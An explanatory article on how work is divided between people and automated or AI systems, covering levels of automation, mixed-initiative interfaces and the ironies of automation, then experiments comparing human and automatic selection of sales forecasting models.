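# How people and AI systems divide the work of choosing methods, judging results and giving feedback

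## Who does what when people and AI systems share a task

Function allocation is the division of a task between people and machines. Psychologists and engineers began studying it around 1950 for air traffic control, and later for cockpits, power stations and chemical plants. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems, took up the question as software took over more office and professional work. The textbook chapter *Automation* gives everyday examples: a phone keyboard that completes phrases, a model that calculates insurance fees from health data, and a car that drives itself but returns control to the driver for the parts of a route it cannot handle. In each case, people still choose the model, live with its results and have to notice when it is wrong.

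### Six jobs in one task

A planner at a company that sells garden furniture has to predict how many chairs customers will buy over the coming weeks. The purchasing department orders stock on the strength of her figure. She works with a forecasting program that reads past sales and produces a prediction. Planner and program share one task, but at least six jobs make it up:

- Setting the goal. Someone decides what the forecast is for. A company that dreads empty shelves wants a different figure from one that dreads a full warehouse.
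- Choosing the method. An average of recent weeks, a seasonal model and a neural network can give different answers from the same sales. Method choice is the decision about which algorithm, model or procedure to use, and experiments have given that job both to people and to automatic selection routines.
- Carrying it out. Someone or something collects the data, runs the calculation and records the number.
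- Judging the result. Before purchasing acts, the planner may ask whether 4,000 chairs in a wet June is plausible.
- Giving feedback. A correction can concern one number, or it can concern the program itself, which may ignore public holidays until its developers add them.
- Holding authority. Someone can stop the program or replace its figure, and answers for the order that follows.

In practice, someone who does one of these jobs may be unable to do another. A planner may have full authority to replace a forecast but no way to tell whether it is good. Or she may judge forecasts well but have nobody to send her feedback to. Saying that "a human makes the final decision" specifies who has authority, but not who does the other five jobs.

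Several terms describe how people and AI systems share a task. In delegation, a planner hands a case or a task to a program. In deferral, the program passes a case to her instead of deciding it, perhaps because the product is new and has no sales history. In an override, she replaces the program's output with her own decision. Reliance means acting on the system's output. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Automation bias is a form of overreliance in which people accept a machine's wrong output, or miss an error because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the person does. Human oversight is a person's duty to watch a system in use, detect its errors and intervene. Complementarity is the hoped-for result in which person and system together do better than either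 does alone.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

A 1951 report on air traffic control by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors gave the first well-known answer to who should do what. Its two-column list described people as better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago and reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and machines as better at speed, force, repetition and calculation. Engineers nicknamed the scheme MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It gives a sensible first division of the chair forecast, in which the program does the arithmetic for every product every night and the planner notices that a competitor has closed down.

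Fitts and his co-authors offered the columns as facts to consider when making a decision, and said they did not want to be too specific. But designers used the columns as a procedure, and the list was still the most popular allocation technique among practitioners in the 1990s. Sensors and computers have since overtaken people in several of the skills in the human column, and a designer who follows the list has to divide the work again each time machines overtake people in another skill.

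In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, replaced the two columns with a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine acting on its own. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that the levels differ in whether the machine suggests, recommends or decides, how it informs the person, and whether the person decides, approves or can only veto.

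At the lowest level, the planner forecasts alone. At the next few levels, the program shows her many candidate forecasts, then a short list, then a single figure. Around the middle, it sends its figure to purchasing once she approves, or sends it unless she objects within a set time. At higher levels, it sends the figure and tells her afterwards, or tells her only if she asks. At the top, it orders the chairs without involving her at all. The program's calculation can be the same whether she has to approve the figure or can only veto it, but if she is away, no order is placed in the first case, while in the second the order goes out without anyone having checked it.

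The scale describes arrangements well but gives little help in choosing one. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) criticizes level taxonomies in general for being largely descriptive and not explaining how or why a given task should go to a human or a machine. Irons and colleagues add that the levels are contentious partly because they leave out how the two sides work together once the designer has fixed the level.

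### Four stages instead of one scale

A single number also hides too much. A program can do nearly all of the analysis and none of the deciding, and no one level describes it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four stages and giving each its own scale. The stages Parasuraman and colleagues named are information acquisition, information analysis, selection of a decision or action, and implementation of the action. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The garden furniture company might set them like this:

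| Stage | What it involves in the chair forecast | One possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering sales, prices, weather and planned promotions | High: the program collects the data every night |
| Information analysis | Turning the data into a predicted figure and a range | High: the program fits a model for every product |
| Decision selection | Settling the figure that purchasing will use | Low: the program shows one suggestion and the planner picks the number |
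| Action implementation | Placing the order with the supplier | Middling: software sends the order after the planner releases it |

A supermarket that sells milk might copy the top two rows and automate the bottom two as well, because it places thousands of small orders a day and a wrong one costs little. Both firms could truthfully report that they use "AI forecasting". The four stages divide deciding and carrying out more finely than the six jobs do, but they leave out setting the goal and choosing the method, which someone has settled before the first stage begins.

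Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide the design of automated systems as well as describe them. A designer proposes a level of automation for a stage, then asks how it would affect the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The designer next considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and how easily the system would fit in with others. For high-stakes work, they recommended low to moderate levels of automation in the decision and action stages, because a person may have to take over if the system fails.

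The evidence is mixed. Irons and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, conclude that automating acquisition, analysis and implementation tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. They report a similar pattern for situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, which can improve when information gathering is automated but tends to decline when the decision is. They cite work by Tatasciore and colleagues as an exception. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, are more doubtful. In a reply to their colleague David Kaber, they agree with much of his criticism of the empirical record, including the point that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real operating environments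 face rather than constrained, artificial situations. For the chair forecast, the table is therefore a good way to describe a design but a weaker basis for predicting how the planner will behave under it.

### Loops, and who takes the next step

People who write about AI policy and product design talk about loops and seldom mention ten levels or four stages. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Human Computation*, distinguish systems with a human in the loop, where human participation is an explicit part of how an AI system works, from systems with an algorithm in the loop, where the AI assists a person who makes the decision. They use "hybrid intelligence" for arrangements in which each side helps the other. "On the loop" usually means that the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in.

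Writers use these terms loosely, and *To automate or not to automate* applies "in the loop" to almost any design that keeps the operator engaged. A practical test is what happens when one side does nothing. If the planner goes home, she is in the loop if no orders go out and on the loop if they go out anyway. If the program crashes and she can still produce a forecast, though more slowly, the algorithm is in her loop.

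All these phrases imply that the roles are fixed in advance. In a mixed-initiative system, either side may take the next step, and the roles can change from moment to moment. The idea grew out of a debate in the 1990s between researchers who wanted software agents that act for the user and researchers who wanted better tools for users to handle directly. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed twelve principles for combining the two approaches. Several call for restraint. The system should weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, ask the user when a doubt matters, be easy to dismiss, and do less but do it correctly when the user's aim is unclear.

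Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. It used a text classifier that his group had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When a user opened a message, the classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for her to correct. If it could not identify a time, it showed the whole week and left the rest to her.

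The rule behind these choices comes from decision theory. Write A for acting, G for the user having the goal, ¬ for "not", u for the value of an outcome and p for the probability that the user has the goal. The expected value of acting is p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G). The expected value of holding back is p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which the system should act:

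p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold probability for acting is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the loss from failing to help someone who wanted help. Suppose the forecasting program finds an email about a chair promotion and could revise the forecast unprompted. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a wanted revision is worth 1, an unwanted one 0.1, a missed one 0.4, and correct silence 1. The harm is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the threshold is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. The program could also ask the planner first. If asking is worth 0.9 when she wants the revision and 0.8 when she doesn't, the program should stay silent when the probability that she wants it is below about 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.875, and revise without asking only above 0.875.

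The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If the planner is deep in other work, an unwanted change disrupts her more, and the program should be more certain before it makes one. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does her more harm, and the threshold falls. LookOut let users enter their own values or set the thresholds directly, so they controlled the most consequential choice in the design, which was how often the program could act without asking. Horvitz reported a working prototype and some timing data from several users, who waited longer before accepting help when a message was long. He did not compare users' results with and without the system, so the paper supports the logic of the rule but does not show how much people gain from it.

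### What automation does to the human's share

Fitts's columns, and to a lesser degree the levels and the stages, treat a task as a fixed set of parts that a designer can move between person and machine. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this kind of substitution cannot work because the real effects of automation are qualitative: it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Once the program forecasts chair sales, the planner's job changes in ways that a list of who does what, drawn up beforehand, would not have included. She keeps a calendar of promotions because the program needs one, learns which products it gets wrong, and explains odd figures to purchasing. She also stops reading the sales records line by line, which was how she used to notice things.

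Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with the question of how to make people and automation get along together. Their criticism applies most strongly to Fitts-style lists. Parasuraman and colleagues share their premise, having already written that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and having made the effects on people their main test of a design. It is still disputed whether anyone can predict those effects stage by stage, and Jamieson and Skraaning, like Kaber, have doubts that count against the model. But a company still has to decide who releases the order, and "getting along" does not settle that. Later writers have tended to keep allocation but treat it less rigidly. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), on people who work with groups of autonomous agents, takes up the view of Roth and colleagues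 that allocation means exploring trade-offs among different ways to divide the work. It includes job design and trust among the things at stake.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the fullest account of how the human's share of the work changes, drawing on process plants and some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but they make errors of their own and leave him whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. This arbitrary collection of tasks usually consists of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

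Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. Something has probably already gone wrong when the expert takes over, so the task requires more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retain and extend it by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

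Operators also lose a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, which is their sense of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense. An operator called in by an alarm has had no such time and must act on minimal information until he has caught up.

Bainbridge thought that watching an automated system was in one respect impossible, because laboratory work on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Judging the computer's decisions is a deeper problem. A company installs a computer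 because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it has decided well. He cannot follow its calculation in real time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. His sense of what looks acceptable is a poor standard if the company distrusted his judgement enough to automate it.

Her remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators cannot prepare them for faults that nobody has foreseen. Where a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these are technically inferior. Systems should also make failures obvious, because automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until the fault can no longer be controlled. The best systems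 may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

This argument is supported by studies of process control, but only part of it applies to a weekly forecast. The half-hour limit on attention does not apply to someone who looks at a report on Monday mornings, but the loss of skill does. A planner who has accepted the program's figures for three years will have little recent practice in forecasting when a supply crisis or a sudden fashion for steel chairs arrives, which is when past sales mislead the program most. The problem of checking a program that forecasts better than the checker applies in full, and it recurs wherever a regulation requires a human check. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's thought to the discipline that grew up around it. Training, procedures, design and automation all treat the variability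 of human performance as something to eliminate or control, but few of them would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. On that view, the planner's occasional departures from the program's figure cause some errors but also help keep the arrangement working.

### Proposals since 2024

The spread of generative AI has led to new schemes for assigning roles to people and AI systems. Of three schemes from 2024, 2025 and 2026, one assigns roles based on many properties of a single task, another on two main properties, and another on the whole workflow around the task. None of the three papers reports a trial of whether work goes better under its scheme than under another.

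Irons and colleagues at Australia's national science agency distinguish three ways of sharing work with AI. In automation, the AI completes the task, including any decision. In augmentation, it informs or advises and the person decides. Collaboration is a sustained exchange in which each round builds on the last. They drew 18 criteria from earlier literature, including complexity, uncertainty, the need to maintain skills, the stakes and whether people enjoy the work. They turned these into a points system in which a high total counts in favour of collaboration, then interviewed and observed 24 experts to score nine tasks from three scientific activities.

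Photographing museum specimens scored 16, by far the lowest, making it a candidate for automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30, which Irons and colleagues read as augmentation. Three reached 35, which suggested collaboration: two steps in working out the structure and function of genes, and the choice of follow-up experiments for growing protein crystals. The ranking is plausible, but the boundaries between modes came from how these nine scores happened to cluster, the researchers set the weights themselves, and pairs of scorers gave opposite answers about 20 per cent of the time before discussing them. The study shows that a small team can apply such a checklist, but it hasn't been tested whether the resulting advice is good, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

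Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, choose the AI's role mainly by the task's risk and complexity, but also consider the preferences of the people involved. They assign simple, low-risk tasks to autonomous AI and tasks in the middle to AI that assists. For complex, high-risk tasks, they propose adversarial AI, which argues against the human's view but leaves the decision to the human. Under this scheme, the weekly chair order would be left mostly to the program. For a decision to stake a year's budget on a new range, the program would challenge the planner's forecast instead of supplying one.

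This framework relies on experiments more than the checklist does, chiefly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was 0.27 for decision tasks, and results were better for tasks that involved creating content. The strongest influence was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was.

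Those results support assigning roles by type of task and by who is better at it. They do not test a grid of risk and complexity, and they are hard to reconcile with part of it. If the program forecasts better than the planner, the average result suggests that adding her judgement will make the forecasts worse, however high the stakes. Afroogh and colleagues answer that people may still catch rare and very costly errors, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Their advice on intermediate risk is also inconsistent. Citing an analysis of patient pathways by Dai and Singh, they advise against any AI for intermediate-risk patients whose condition is highly uncertain, yet elsewhere they recommend AI assistance for intermediate-risk work and say that nothing justifies leaving AI out entirely. They call for validation in particular fields. The experiments they rely on all predate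 2025, so the averages may not hold for newer systems. However, any company can repeat the underlying comparison by scoring past forecasts from its planner and its program against actual sales.

In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) recommend documenting the whole workflow rather than a single task. The record should cover what the AI agent may generate, recommend, decide or execute, where people review or override it, and what happens when it fails. If the agent saves time on a first draft, people may spend that time checking and repairing the draft, and a measure of the drafting alone will miss this.

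They draw the boundary between person and agent by asking whether a qualified person can inspect the output and see that it is wrong, whether someone can reverse the error before it does serious harm, and what follows if the decision is wrong, late or hard to contest. The chair forecast does poorly on the first question because nobody knows the true figure until the customers have come or stayed away. It does better on the second while the supplier still accepts cancellations. A company could therefore give the program more freedom by negotiating a longer cancellation period.

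Wu and colleagues also return to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators. The tasks easiest to delegate are frequent, well defined and checkable, and junior staff learn to recognise bad results by doing those same tasks. Three of their six conditions for genuine augmentation therefore concern whether workers keep learning, whether careers still have entry points, and whether the work keeps its purpose. The other three concern lasting net value, human control, and clear responsibility for errors and recovery. A workflow can meet these last three at first and fail later, even if its procedures stay the same, because later reviewers have never done the work they review.

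The evidence for this is thin so far. Wu and colleagues use the example of a social survey in which researchers decide the purpose, seed questions and interpretation, while an AI interviewer rephrases questions and asks follow-ups. They propose a pilot comparing the AI interviewer with a human interviewer and a fixed questionnaire, but do not report running it. Ordinary measures are also incomplete. In the Singapore labour statistics they cite, 70.7 per cent of firms that had adopted AI reported higher worker productivity, but the statistics do not fully account for the checking and rework behind that gain.

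## Choosing the algorithm: human judgement against automatic selection

A planner can choose a model from the list in her forecasting program or let the program choose one automatically. Researchers can test whether the planner or the program chooses better by comparing the forecasts from their chosen models with the next year's sales.

The American computer scientist John Rice set out the general problem in 1976, in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. His formulation has five parts:

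- Problems. Each problem x belongs to a set P. For the planner, x is one product's sales history and the months she has to forecast.
- Features. f(x) is a short description of the problem, such as the length of the history or the strength of the summer peak.
- Algorithms. A is the set of candidates.
- Performance. p(a, x) measures how well algorithm a does on problem x.
- A selection rule. S takes the features and returns an algorithm, S(f(x)).

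The aim is to find the rule S that maximises p(S(f(x)), x) over the problems that matter. The rule chooses a model using only the features f(x). If the features are just the length of the sales history and the strength of the summer peak, a parasol and a barbecue that match on both get the same model, even if parasol sales rise every year and barbecue sales are flat.

Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, cite earlier work in which using the most appropriate model for each series typically improved accuracy by as much as 25 to 30 per cent. But when they applied a standard automatic rule to 1,428 monthly series, with four models to choose from, it picked the best one only 36 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking at random.

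### How software chooses

Forecasting software often uses an information criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting past data and penalises it for complexity. The best known comes from the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters estimated from the data, L is the likelihood (how probable the observed data are under the model with its best-fitting parameters), and ln is the natural logarithm. The software fits every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest AIC. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level-only model of chair sales has 3 parameters and ln L = −300, which gives an AIC of 606. A seasonal model has 15 parameters and fits better, with ln L = −290, but its AIC is 610. The software picks the level-only model because the seasonal model's better fit lowers the AIC by 20, while its 12 extra parameters raise it by 24. For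 short histories the software often uses a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of observations, and so penalises extra parameters more heavily when data are scarce.

AIC can favour a model that predicts next month well over one that predicts next summer well, which is a problem for anyone who orders stock months in advance. AIC relies on fitting by likelihood, which generally minimises the error one step ahead. As Petropoulos and colleagues explain, the same parameters would also be best for longer horizons only if the data came from that model, and real sales data rarely come from any of the candidate models.

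Validation deals with this more directly. The software sets aside the last part of the history, fits each candidate to the rest, and measures the error of its forecasts for the months set aside. It can repeat this from several starting points so that one odd season doesn't decide the outcome. If her supplier takes three months, the planner can have the software score forecasts made three months ahead, and she can choose an error measure that reflects what mistakes cost the company. Validation needs enough history to set some aside, which is difficult for a chair that has been on sale for only 18 months.

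Other software chooses a model based on features of the series, much as in Rice's scheme. Experts write rules such as "if the history is short and noisy, use a simple model", or a program learns them from results on many earlier series. These methods depend heavily on which features and rules they use, and forecasters have not agreed on a standard set.

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, extends the search from a short list of models to thousands of combinations. A machine-learning algorithm has settings, called hyperparameters, that someone fixes before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The best algorithm under one group of settings may be mediocre under another, so an AutoML system searches both together:

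(a*, λ*) = the pair (a, λ) with the lowest V(a, λ)

where a is an algorithm, λ a group of settings for it, and V the average error on validation data. In a survey paper on AutoML users, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, explain that two open-source systems, Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn, do this by treating the choice of algorithm as one more setting. Trying every combination would take too long. The systems instead test some combinations, use the results to estimate which untested ones look promising, test those, and continue. Auto-sklearn can also start from settings that worked on earlier data sets.

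The output is usually a pipeline, which includes steps such as filling in missing values before the algorithm runs. It may also be an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the system combines. One method builds the ensemble by adding one model at a time, keeping each only if it improves the combined predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that a single run can generate hundreds of models, which makes the process harder to interpret and control than any one model.

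### What remains for the person

Even fully automatic selection starts from a set of candidate algorithms, data and a measure of success, and people supply all three in the systems described so far.

The candidate set limits what selection can achieve. Petropoulos and colleagues count thirty models in the exponential smoothing family, a group of methods that weight recent sales more heavily than old ones. No selection rule can capture the effect of a promotion if none of the candidate models can represent it. Having many methods to choose from doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. More than 250 people and teams entered the VN1 competition in 2024, which asked them to predict 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. According to the practitioner journal Foresight (2025), surprisingly few of them beat the naive forecast, which simply repeats the latest figure.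 A planner can guard against doing worse than the naive forecast, with little effort, by including it among her candidates.

Someone who knows where the data came from needs to check them. If a warehouse ran out of chairs last July, recorded sales understate demand, and a model that predicts the shortage will score better on both AIC and validation. Wang and colleagues observed in 2021 that AutoML concentrated on building models and offered little for preparing data or monitoring a model in use. Auto-WEKA, for instance, did not help users examine the quality of the training data.

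The measure of success is the least technical of the three inputs, and it can determine the winner. It may include computing time as well as accuracy, since a slightly better forecast is not always worth a much longer calculation. The way it counts errors also matters, and the result of the largest experiment on human model selection depends on which measure is used.

### People against AIC

Most leading forecasting systems let people choose the model, but Petropoulos and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how well people choose. More than 900 people started their experiment and 693 finished: 487 students, 90 practitioners, 44 researchers and 72 others. The top 20 participants were to receive £50 each.

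The researchers took 32 monthly series from the M3 competition, a collection of 3,003 real series that forecasters use to compare methods. They showed participants five years of each series and kept the sixth hidden to score the choice. The four candidates were all exponential smoothing models. One estimated only the current level of sales, one added seasonality, one added a trend that flattens out over time, and one added both.

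About half the participants (341) looked at the forecasts from four models and submitted the model they preferred. The other 352 used a procedure called "model-build", in which they ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw seasonality, and the program used the matching model. AIC selected from the same four models.

Three measures of error appear in the results. The mean percentage error shows bias: a negative figure means that forecasts were too high on average. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) ignores direction and divides each miss by actual sales. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average miss by the average change from one month to the next in the product's own history:

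MASE = [(1/H) Σ |yₜ − fₜ|] / [(1/(n − 1)) Σ |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|]

Here y is actual sales, f is the forecast, H is the number of months forecast and n is the number of months of history. The upper sum runs over the forecast months and the lower one over the history. On all three measures, values closer to zero are better.

| How the forecast was chosen | Mean percentage error | MAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
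| One model at random | −2.91 | 24.52 | 1.104 |
| One model by AIC | −5.93 | 24.59 | 0.971 |
| One model, chosen directly by a person | −1.52 | 23.48 | 1.031 |
| One model, from a person's judgement of trend and seasonality | −2.45 | 23.30 | 0.982 |
| Average of all four models | −2.90 | 21.96 | 0.985 |
| Average of all four, weighted by AIC | −4.84 | 23.39 | 0.931 |
| Average of the two best models by AIC | −4.65 | 23.12 | 0.921 |
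| Half AIC's model, half a person's | −3.96 | 22.93 | 0.930 |
| Five people's judgements of trend and seasonality combined | −2.43 | 21.68 | 0.903 |

Petropoulos and colleagues describe human selection as "on par, if not better" than the algorithm, which holds for bias and MAPE. On MASE, selection by AIC did clearly better than people who chose a model directly (0.971 against 1.031) and slightly better than people who judged trend and seasonality.

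The disagreement probably comes from the way MAPE treats forecasts that are too high. If a planner forecasts 150 chairs and sells 100, her error is 50 per cent. If she forecasts 100 and sells 150, it is 33 per cent, though she is 50 chairs out either way. MASE counts the two misses equally. AIC's forecasts were about 6 per cent too high on average, which raised its MAPE more than forecasts that were too low would have. On that measure, AIC did very slightly worse than picking a model at random, so it is a weak benchmark for human judgement. A company with a full warehouse may have good reason to count over-forecasting more heavily, but it should decide that before comparing people's choices with software's.

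People had a clearer advantage in avoiding the worst of the four models. They picked it less often than AIC did, especially when they judged trend and seasonality separately. For a planner, this may matter more than finding the best model, because the worst one can leave shelves empty.

The models that people and AIC chose suggest why. A model with a trend was best for 44 per cent of the series, but AIC chose one for only 22 per cent because it penalises complexity. When a forecast misses a trend, its error grows every month. People who chose a model directly erred in the other direction, picking a seasonal one 65 per cent of the time when one was best for 44 per cent. This fits the warning in *Judgmental adjustments*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, that forecasters tend to see nonexistent patterns in noisy series. In this set of series, seeing too much seasonality seems to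 have done less damage than missing trends.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to other products. With 693 participants, the average human score is precise, but the comparison with AIC rests on 32 series. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between series accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in MASE, and differences between people for less than 1 per cent. The researchers also picked the series by hand so that AIC would find the best model in half of them. They argue that this favoured AIC, which finds the best model less often in the full collection. This is a fair point about AIC's success rate, but hand-picked series can still differ from a company's products in other ways.

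Practitioners did about as well as students, except that they had lower MASE when they judged trend and seasonality. Participants saw the AIC values in some rounds and the models' fit to past sales in others, but neither changed the results enough for the researchers to keep it in their model of the results. Asking participants about trend and seasonality instead of asking them to choose a model lowered MASE by about 0.05. Part of that improvement may come from the additional trend and seasonal charts that only this group received.

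### Judgement or averaging?

Combinations had the lowest errors in the table. An average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one because their errors partly cancel. If one forecast is 20 chairs too high and the other is 10 too low, the average is only 5 too high. So when a combination that includes people does well, the reason may be their judgement or the averaging.

Averaging explains the half-and-half combination's gain on MASE. Combining AIC's choice with a person's reduced the error from 0.971 to 0.930, while combining AIC's first and second choices reduced it to 0.921. The human version did slightly better on MAPE, 22.93 against 23.12, and had less bias. The comparison is imperfect because a person who agrees with AIC adds nothing to the combination, whereas AIC's top two models always differ. But these results give no sign that a company needs a person to get most of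 the benefit.

Half-and-half mixing makes it less risky to let people choose. It gave a lower MASE than AIC alone for 90 per cent of participants and a lower MAPE for 99 per cent. Among those who judged trend and seasonality, the gap in MASE between the best and worst performers shrank from 0.314 to 0.136. A firm that cannot tell which of its people choose well could use the mixture as a safeguard.

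Groups of five provide better evidence for judgement. Each person voted for a model, and the votes set the models' weights in the forecast, so three votes for a seasonal model and two for a model with a trend produced a 60/40 mixture. This gave the lowest MASE, 0.903, and the lowest MAPE. Random votes would have tended towards an equal average of all four models, which scored 0.985, so people's votes carried information about which models suited which series. The researchers also tried using only the model with the most votes, which removes the averaging except in a tie. The results varied widely between groups and were worse than the weighted mixture's, but still beat AIC on average.

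Averaging AIC's two best models gives about three-quarters of the improvement in MASE that the five people achieved over AIC alone, so on that measure human judgement adds a modest amount to what software can do by averaging. On MAPE, most of the gain comes without any selection. An equal average of all four models scored 21.96, close to the group's 21.68 and better than any single choice.

Having five people choose the algorithm for every product is expensive, and a large retailer may need millions of forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest saving group judgement for products that are both important and hard to forecast, which are often a small fraction of the range. The garden furniture company might have five people choose the algorithm for its best-selling chair and let the software choose for its cushions.

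De Baets and Harvey (2020), in *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, found more support for human choice. In their first experiment, 191 people selected the model they thought performed best, and their choices beat an average of the models' forecasts. People did better still when the models differed more in quality and when the data were less noisy, which helps to explain the conflict with the earlier results. Averaging keeps a plainly poor model's errors in the forecast, while a person who can see that model's record will drop it. Averaging is safer when all the models are reasonable and noisy data make the differences between them hard to see.

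In De Baets and Harvey's second experiment, 161 people made a forecast, received a model's forecast as advice, and could then revise their own. Better models influenced them more, and with experience they followed good models more readily. The researchers conclude that people can learn from a visual record of past performance. A planner can learn this way if her program shows last year's forecasts next to last year's sales, rather than only the next forecast.

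Selection and averaging can also work together. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2019), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, note substantial evidence that combining forecasts reduces error, but ask whether every forecast belongs in the combination. Because people are relatively good at spotting the worst model, the planner could remove the implausible candidates and let the software average the rest. The experiments make this reasonable to try, although none of them tested it.

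### How much of the model to hand over

People did better when they answered two yes-or-no questions than when they picked from a list. The evidence is mixed on whether giving them still finer control over the model helps.

Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025), in *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models*, let people set the parameter of the simplest exponential smoothing model. The model updates its estimate of the sales level each month:

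new level = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × old level

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. If the old level is 400 chairs and the latest month brings 500, an α of 0.2 moves the level to 420 and 0.8 moves it to 480. Setting α therefore means deciding how much weight to give the latest month. Petropoulos and Spiliotis found that human judgement could improve accuracy here, but also that people anchored, staying too close to an initial value.

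In an experiment reported in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024), giving people more control over a forecast led to more harmful changes. Online workers with sales or management roles, or students aiming for such jobs, reviewed two-week forecasts of Walmart food sales. One group saw only the forecast. Another also saw its components: the general level, the weekly and yearly patterns, and the effects of events such as Memorial Day. A third group could also redraw the level and the weekly and yearly patterns. Seeing the components reduced harmful changes to the forecast, but being able to redraw them led to widely varying changes that did the most harm overall.

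In model-build, people ticked a box for seasonality and the software estimated the size of the seasonal effect, whereas Feddersen's third group could set the size by hand. He also paid all three groups a bonus for improving a forecast and charged no penalty for making it worse, so participants lost no money by making bold changes. Together, the experiments suggest asking people whether a pattern exists and will continue, and letting the software estimate its size. For example, the planner may know that a rival's closure will keep demand high next year, but she is unlikely to know that the effect on Mondays is 16.5 units.

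### Turning human judgement into a rule

People who choose between models on a screen can look at the forecast itself and ask whether it resembles a plausible future for the product. The standard methods, AIC and validation, compare a model only with sales that have already happened, and rely on it continuing to work. *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* (Petropoulos and Siemsen, 2023) turned the human approach into an automatic criterion. The criterion compares each model's forecasts for the coming months with past sales and favours forecasts that are representative of those sales. A flat forecast would score badly for a product that has always peaked in summer.

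Their mathematical appendix shows when this should help. Imagine a product whose sales are higher by an amount γ in every second period, with random noise of standard deviation σ. One model includes the alternating pattern and the other predicts only a level. If both estimate their parameters without error, AICc will on average choose the correct model only when

ln(1 + γ²/4σ²) > 2(n − 1) / [(n − 2)(n − 3)]

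The left side grows with the strength of the pattern relative to the noise, and the right side shrinks as the history gets longer. If sales rise by 10 units in every second period and the company has 20 observations, AICc selects the model with the pattern only while σ is below about 14. With 80 observations, the limit rises to about 31. AICc can therefore leave out a real seasonal pattern in a new product's erratic sales because the improvement in fit is too small to offset the penalty for the extra parameter.

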